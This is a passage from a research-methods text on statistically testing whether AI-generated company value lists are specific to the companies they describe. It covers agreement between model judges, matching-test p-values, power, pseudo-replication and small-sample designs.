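Models may need clear instructions to use such an option. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) had a model rate how strongly people expressed ten basic human values in their private chats. A rating of 1 meant the person acted against the value, and a separate code meant the chat contained no evidence about it. In early tests without the code, models gave low ratings to values that had not come up.

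Even with the code, 38% of one model's ratings were initially 1s, compared with 3.4% for the more powerful GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 had found no evidence in about two thirds of the cases that the weaker model rated 1. When the researchers explained the difference more explicitly, the number of 1s fell from 767 to 359.

Their main study also included an identification test that avoids many of the problems with names and slogans. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs, each from a different relationship or group. The researchers built a value profile for each log from 70% of its conversations. They then used a simple rule, based only on the ten value ratings, to assign the held-out conversations to the most similar profile. The rule was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% by chance.

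On the same scale as kappa, this is about 0.18, slightly below the 0.23 for the delivery companies. A researcher could likewise reduce each generated list to a ranking of the twenty value items before matching it to the employees' rankings. This removes slogans and sector words, but the ranking can still reflect the generator's training data. It also discards the definitions, which may contain much of what makes a list distinctive.

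### Agreement between judges

Researchers often justify using a model as a judge by showing that it agrees with people. In VIAS, the study of workplace dilemmas, Mittal and colleagues had a model judge whether answers complied with particular values, and two people labelled 248 of the same cases.

| Pair | Same label | Kappa | 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76.6% | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
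| First person and model judge | 80.6% | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.60 |
| Second person and model judge | 81.5% | 0.43 | 0.27 to 0.55 |

The percentages look much better than the kappas because about 80% of the labels were "complies". Two people who each chose "complies" at random 80% of the time and another label the rest of the time would agree in about 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²).

The judge agreed with each person more than the two people agreed with each other. This could mean its labels were less erratic than either person's, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. When both people gave the same label, the judge matched it 90.5% of the time.

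A second model judge agreed less with the people, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. The two model judges agreed far more with each other, with a kappa of 0.71, than either did with a person. If the people's labels are a reasonable guide, the models may be making some of the same mistakes. Mittal and colleagues caution that "agreement does not establish accuracy".

Judges that mostly agree can still give very different totals. The two judge models agreed on 87.6% of 41,376 labels, but the share of dilemmas in which one model's answers met every relevant value was 60.8% according to the first judge and 44.8% according to the second. The second judge's figures were 16 to 17 points lower for all three models that wrote the answers. One of these models was from the first judge's family and another was from the second's, so the similar gaps suggest no obvious preference by either judge for models from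 its own family.

Both judges also reached the same conclusion in all nine comparisons between methods that the researchers checked, so differences between methods may be more trustworthy than the totals. For value lists, this would mean reporting how much better a rater model does with generated lists than with the sector-only list, rather than relying on its overall accuracy.

*Value Faces* reports higher agreement for ratings averaged over many conversations. Twelve models rated four of the researchers' own chat logs, and the resulting value profiles had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. It ranged from 0.86 for one log to 0.69 for the shortest, which had 24 conversations. On single conversations, two models' ratings of the same value differed by an average of 0.84 points on a 1-to-5 scale. A generated value list is closer in length to a single conversation than to a whole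 chat log, so the lower agreement on single conversations may be the better guide.

As with fit scores, part of the 0.81 may come from an average profile that all the logs share. This is more likely because all four logs came from groups of friends. The researchers could check by correlating one model's profile of one log with another model's profile of a different log. If the result were 0.75, very little of the agreement would be specific to the individual logs.

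Koo and colleagues asked participants in which of two relationships they showed more of a value, before showing them the system's results. Excluding neutral answers, participants chose the same relationship as the system 71.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The questions covered the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement would probably be lower for smaller ones.

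An identification test has an advantage over all these studies because the researcher knows which company each list was written for and can measure accuracy directly. High agreement between raters adds little to that measurement. For example, two models that both match lists to summaries in order of length, longest with longest, would agree on every answer and have a kappa of 1. If length were unrelated to the company, they would be right only 25% of the time on average.

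Low agreement is just as hard to interpret when accuracy is modest. Two raters who are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of the lists, but two who are each 42% accurate could agree on all or none. Their confusion matrices are more informative. If human raters mostly confuse source A with source B while a model confuses B with D, they are probably using different clues, even if both score 42%.

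## How many organisations a test needs

The 100 raters who matched the delivery companies' lists to employee summaries all judged lists for the same four companies. In a test of whether a model can describe companies in general, the number of companies matters at least as much as the number of raters. Four is the fewest companies that can give a p-value below 0.05 when each list goes to a different company, and then only if every match is correct.

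### The smallest possible p-value

There are *n*! (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) possible assignments for *n* lists, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/*n*!. The table also shows how many lists a rater has to match correctly for a p-value of 0.05 or less.

| Companies | Possible assignments | Smallest possible p-value | Correct matches needed | p-value with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | not possible | – |
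| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | not possible | – |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 4 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 | 5 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.022 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.0002 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | practically 0 | 4 | 0.019 |

With two companies, a perfect result has a 50% chance of occurring by chance alone, so the exchanges between two users and between two regions could not be significant on their own. Going from three companies to five lowers the smallest possible p-value by a factor of 20, but surveying more employees at the same three companies doesn't lower it.

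### How many matches guessing produces

The fourth column shows that a rater needs five correct matches with five companies but only four with six or more. This odd pattern follows from an old result about random matching.

If a rater assigns *n* lists to *n* companies at random, each list has a 1/*n* chance of going to the right company. The average number of correct matches is therefore *n* × 1/*n* = 1, however many lists there are.

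There are 10 ways to choose which three of the five lists are matched correctly. The other two must then be the wrong way round, so 10 of the 120 possible assignments have exactly three correct matches. None has exactly four, because the last list would have only its own company left, and one has all five. The probability of three or more correct matches is therefore 11/120, or about 0.09, which is too high for the usual 0.05 threshold.

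With six lists, there are 15 ways to get exactly four right and one way to get all six right, so the probability of four or more is 16/720, or about 0.02. In general, the probability of exactly *k* correct matches is

(1/*k*!) × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/(*n* − *k*)!).

As *n* grows, the number of correct matches made by chance quickly approaches a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The probability of three or more correct matches is then about 0.08, and the probability of four or more is about 0.019.

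*On statistical deficiency* (Nelson, 2020) traces the mathematics to a puzzle that Pierre Raymond de Montmort published in 1713, often told as a story about guests who get their hats back at random. Thomas Young may have been the first to test a hypothesis with it, in 1819, when he matched Basque words to Egyptian ones. By the 1930s, psychologists were using the "matching method" to test whether judges could connect handwriting or photographs with the right people. Chapman published a table of the probabilities in 1934. Vernon's *The evaluation of the matching method* (1936) recommended it when there were few judges and few correct matches, and the only question was whether the result was better than chance.

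The method was later largely forgotten. Evans, Hughes and Houston (2002) rediscovered it in *Significance-testing the validity of idiographic methods* and proposed that four correct matches are enough, however many items the judge must match. With five items, the judge must match all five correctly, because getting exactly four right is impossible. A follow-up by Evans, Carlyle and Paz (2023), *Rigorous idiography*, describes a therapist who correctly matched all 19 of her clients in a drug treatment programme to diagrams of their beliefs.

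It also describes a study that misapplied the rule. The researchers compared offenders' original crimes with their later incidents in a secure hospital on 86 features, and counted four shared features as a match. Sixty of the 97 incidents matched. But an incident and a crime could easily share four common features out of 86 by chance, and the researchers had not matched incidents to offenders one to one. Someone testing value lists could easily make the same mistake by treating four values that appear in both a generated list and an employee survey as four correct matches.

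The rule also doesn't apply when the choices are independent. Suppose five raters each see a different list and choose freely among the same five companies. The average from guessing is again one correct answer, but the number correct now follows a binomial distribution. Exactly four correct is possible, and the probability of three or more is 0.058 instead of 0.092. With four options, 100 raters who guessed would get 25 correct answers on average, so four would be far below chance.

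### How likely a real ability is to show up

A test can have a low enough minimum p-value and still be unlikely to detect anything. Suppose a rater recognises each list with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, and matches the rest at random. The chance of reaching the required number of correct matches is:

| Companies | Correct matches needed | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
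| 4 | 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 35% |
| 20 | 4 | 76% |
| 30 | 4 | 94% |

Adding a fifth company makes success less likely, because the rater then has to meet a much stricter standard (0.008 instead of 0.042). Even a test with ten companies would miss this ability about two times in three.

Nelson is more pessimistic, arguing that adding items to a matching test hardly helps. In his simulations, an ordinary correlation test with 100 cases had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.277, while counting matches had only a 5% chance. Part of the gap may come from the thresholds. He gives the probability of four or more matches as 0.0417, which is correct for four items, but with 100 items it is about 0.019. If he rejected the null hypothesis at four matches, his matching test was stricter than the correlation test.

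More importantly, his matches are cases with exactly the same rank on two scales. The more cases there are, the closer together they lie on each scale, so a small error is enough to change a rank. Companies can differ in many values at once, which gives more ways to tell them apart. But if a test included 100 retail banks, some would probably be so alike that their lists were nearly interchangeable.

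Adding up the fit scores usually makes better use of the data than counting matches. In a simple model, each cell of the fit matrix is the sum of a row effect, a column effect, random scatter and, on the diagonal, the true own-list advantage. If the scatter has a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the estimated advantage is *s*/√(*n* − 1). If *s* is 0.05, a normal approximation gives the permutation test about an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.05 with 8 companies, or an advantage of 0.025 with 26. Halving the advantage roughly quadruples the number of companies needed, so researchers who expect generic lists need a larger test.

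### Why more raters cannot replace companies

Of the 100 raters of the delivery companies' lists, 42 were right, compared with 25 expected by chance. If their answers are independent, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points and the result is almost four standard errors above chance, which gives a p-value well below 0.001.

However, the researcher can also permute the company labels in the confusion matrix. Of the 24 possible assignments, the true one gives the most correct answers (42, compared with 31 for the next best), so the p-value is 1/24. With 10,000 raters and the same percentages, this p-value would still be 1/24, even though the first calculation would put the result 39 standard errors above chance.

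The first calculation rules out blind guessing as an explanation for how often the raters were right. The second shows that lists unrelated to the companies would match them this well about once in 24 tests.

Suppose one bank is cautious and another is bold. A model that knows nothing about either writes one list about caution and one about boldness, then assigns them to the banks at random. It has a 50% chance of assigning them correctly, and if it does, all 1,000 raters in a test may match the lists to the right banks. Their agreement would show that the lists are easy to tell apart, but the model would have assigned them correctly by luck.

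Treating the 1,000 answers as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about the model is called *pseudo-replication*. The usual way to measure how much it exaggerates the evidence is the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of raters per list and ρ is the share of the variance in their answers that comes from which list they saw. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0.10, the results are:

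| Companies | Raters per list | Total raters | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 4 | 250 | 1,000 | 25.9 | 39 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 1.4 | 71 |

With four companies, the effective sample size can never exceed 4/0.10, or 40, so 100 raters spread over 20 companies give a more precise estimate than any number of raters spread over four. In the original test, the design effect raises the standard error from 4.3 to 8.0 percentage points, which puts the raters 2.1 standard errors above chance instead of four. Even this overstates the evidence, because with only four lists a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom would be more appropriate, and it requires 2.35 standard errors for a one-sided p-value of 0.05. The Australian strategy study had much less of this problem because it used 20 companies.

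Psychologists have argued about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for treating the words in an experiment as if they were the only words of interest, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". A researcher might find that people read ten nouns faster than ten verbs and conclude that nouns are easier to read, when those ten nouns just happened to be easy. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, ran simulations in which standard tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended in extreme cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that social psychologists seldom took account of how they had sampled the photographs or people in their experiments.

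Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) object in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that researchers often misunderstood Clark's advice, and that a separate analysis of the items is often unnecessary if the design matches or counterbalances them. A swap test counterbalances the lists, since every workforce scores every list. This controls for lists that appeal to everyone, but not for a list that resembles its own company by accident, because each list has only one company of its own.

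Vernon had already described the problem for matching experiments in *A note on the standard error in the contingency matching technique* (1936). A matching result has two standard errors, he explained, one for the judges and one for the material they match. He wanted a total of at least a hundred judges and at least a hundred items of material, as in a study of correlation. Few tests of value lists could include a hundred companies, but many could include more than four.

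The chance of detecting a real effect also has a limit that extra raters cannot raise. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, calculated this limit for experiments in which participants respond to a sample of "targets", such as faces. In one design, half the targets belong to each condition, and the researcher looks for a medium-sized difference between conditions. If differences among the targets account for 30% of the variance, the chance of detecting the effect levels off at roughly 20% with 8 targets and 70% with 32, however many people take part. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets.

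### Swapping only within an industry

When the companies come from different industries, swapping lists only within each one reduces the number of assignments, sometimes drastically. With six companies, the number depends on how they are grouped:

| Six companies | Permitted assignments | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One industry of six | 720 | 0.001 |
| Two industries of three | 6 × 6 = 36 | 0.028 |
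| Three industries of two | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 0.125 |

A test with three pairs of competitors has only eight possible assignments, so its p-value can't be below 0.125. At least five pairs are needed for a p-value below 0.05, since they allow 32 assignments and a minimum of 0.031. Five industries with four companies each allow 24⁵ assignments, or almost eight million. A random sample of 9,999 of these, plus the true assignment, is enough for p-values down to 0.0001.

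The rule of four correct matches also fails here. A model that could identify the industry of all 20 companies but nothing else would average one correct match per industry, or five in total, and would get at least four right 74% of the time. If lists can only move within their own industry, the researcher needs 10 correct matches out of 20 for a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.032).

Testing six organisations from one industry therefore allows a lower p-value than testing three pairs, but it provides evidence only about that industry. If models describe banks well because the press writes a lot about them, a test with six banks will provide little evidence about parcel companies. Four organisations from each of five industries is a reasonable compromise for a researcher who can afford 20 surveys.

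### Ways to get more out of a small test

Adding companies is the best remedy but usually the hardest, because every company has to agree to a survey. The effort need not rise in proportion to the number of companies, though. A researcher who can survey 1,200 employees could question 300 at each of four companies or 60 at each of 20. If ICC(1) is 0.02, as in the earlier example of split workforces, the smaller samples lower the reliability of each company's average from 0.86 to 0.55, and the lists' distinctive fit would shrink by about a fifth. But the standard error would fall by about 60%, since √(3/19) is about 0.4, unless the noisier averages also greatly increased the scatter in the fit matrix. Judd and colleagues similarly advise that if one sample is much smaller than the other and both vary about equally, it usually helps more to enlarge the smaller one.

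Each rater can read the four lists from one industry instead of all 20, while other raters cover the other industries. Judd and colleagues recommend this kind of design when each answer takes a lot of effort. In their example, 30 people who each give 15 responses can cover 45 targets instead of 15 if the researcher splits them into three groups with different targets.

An easier way to add sources is to treat business units as separate ones. Suppose each of the four delivery companies has five departments, and the model writes a list for each department. Exchanging lists within each company then allows 120⁴ assignments, or about 207 million. A significant result would show that the lists distinguish departments, such as the call centre and the legal department, which is useful if the company wants separate lists. But it would not show that they distinguish one employer from another. To test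 that, the researcher could exchange the lists of the four call centres, but this allows only 24 assignments again. If the model writes only one list per company, surveying each department separately doesn't add any assignments either.

Generating ten lists per company costs almost nothing and reduces the effect of random differences between runs. But if the model wrongly associates company B with thrift, all ten of B's lists may repeat the mistake, and a lucky guess would likewise improve all ten. With four companies, the researcher should average each company's ten lists, or move them together as a block, rather than treat all 40 lists as independent.

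*Mixed models*, which Judd and colleagues recommend, estimate the variation among raters and among lists at the same time. They are a good choice when there are many of both, and they can handle raters who each saw only some of the lists. With four companies, however, their results depend heavily on assumptions. Even a simple regression has this problem. A regression on the delivery companies' fit matrix, with one term for each list, one for each workforce and one for the own-list advantage, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.0002 for the advantage. The permutation test gave 0.042 with the same 16 numbers. The regression's p-value is lower because it assumes that the remaining scatter is independent, equally large in every cell and normally distributed, which nobody can check with so little data.

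Methods for small numbers of clusters, which economists often need when a policy changes in only a few states, also have limits. One method reverses the signs of the cluster estimates in every possible combination, assuming that positive and negative errors are equally likely. If each company is a cluster, four companies give 16 combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, which is worse than 1/24. With five companies, the smallest is 1/32, or about 0.031.

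Reporting an interval shows how large the advantage might be and avoids some disputes about thresholds. After removing the row and column averages, the four delivery companies have advantages of about 0.04, 0.09, 0.14 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.094. If they are treated as a random sample of delivery companies, the 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.16. An advantage of 0.03 would mean the lists are barely more specific than generic ones, while 0.16 would make them very useful. With 20 companies and the same spread, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.11. Both intervals assume that the advantages are roughly normal and independent, although companies in the same matrix share some scores.

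Researchers can also pool small tests. *Het matchen in de psychologie* (Spitz, 1953) includes a table for combining up to 30 matchings of three items each. One matching of three companies can't give a p-value below 1/6, but two perfect matchings with different companies give 1/36, or 0.028. Ten pairs of competitors, all matched correctly, would give a p-value below 0.001.

Pooling takes little work if researchers publish their full fit matrices, including those from tests that found nothing. If they publish only successful tests, a record of ten correct pairs may leave out ten failed ones. The tests should also use different companies, because ten teams that test the same model on the same two famous banks will mostly reproduce the same chance result.
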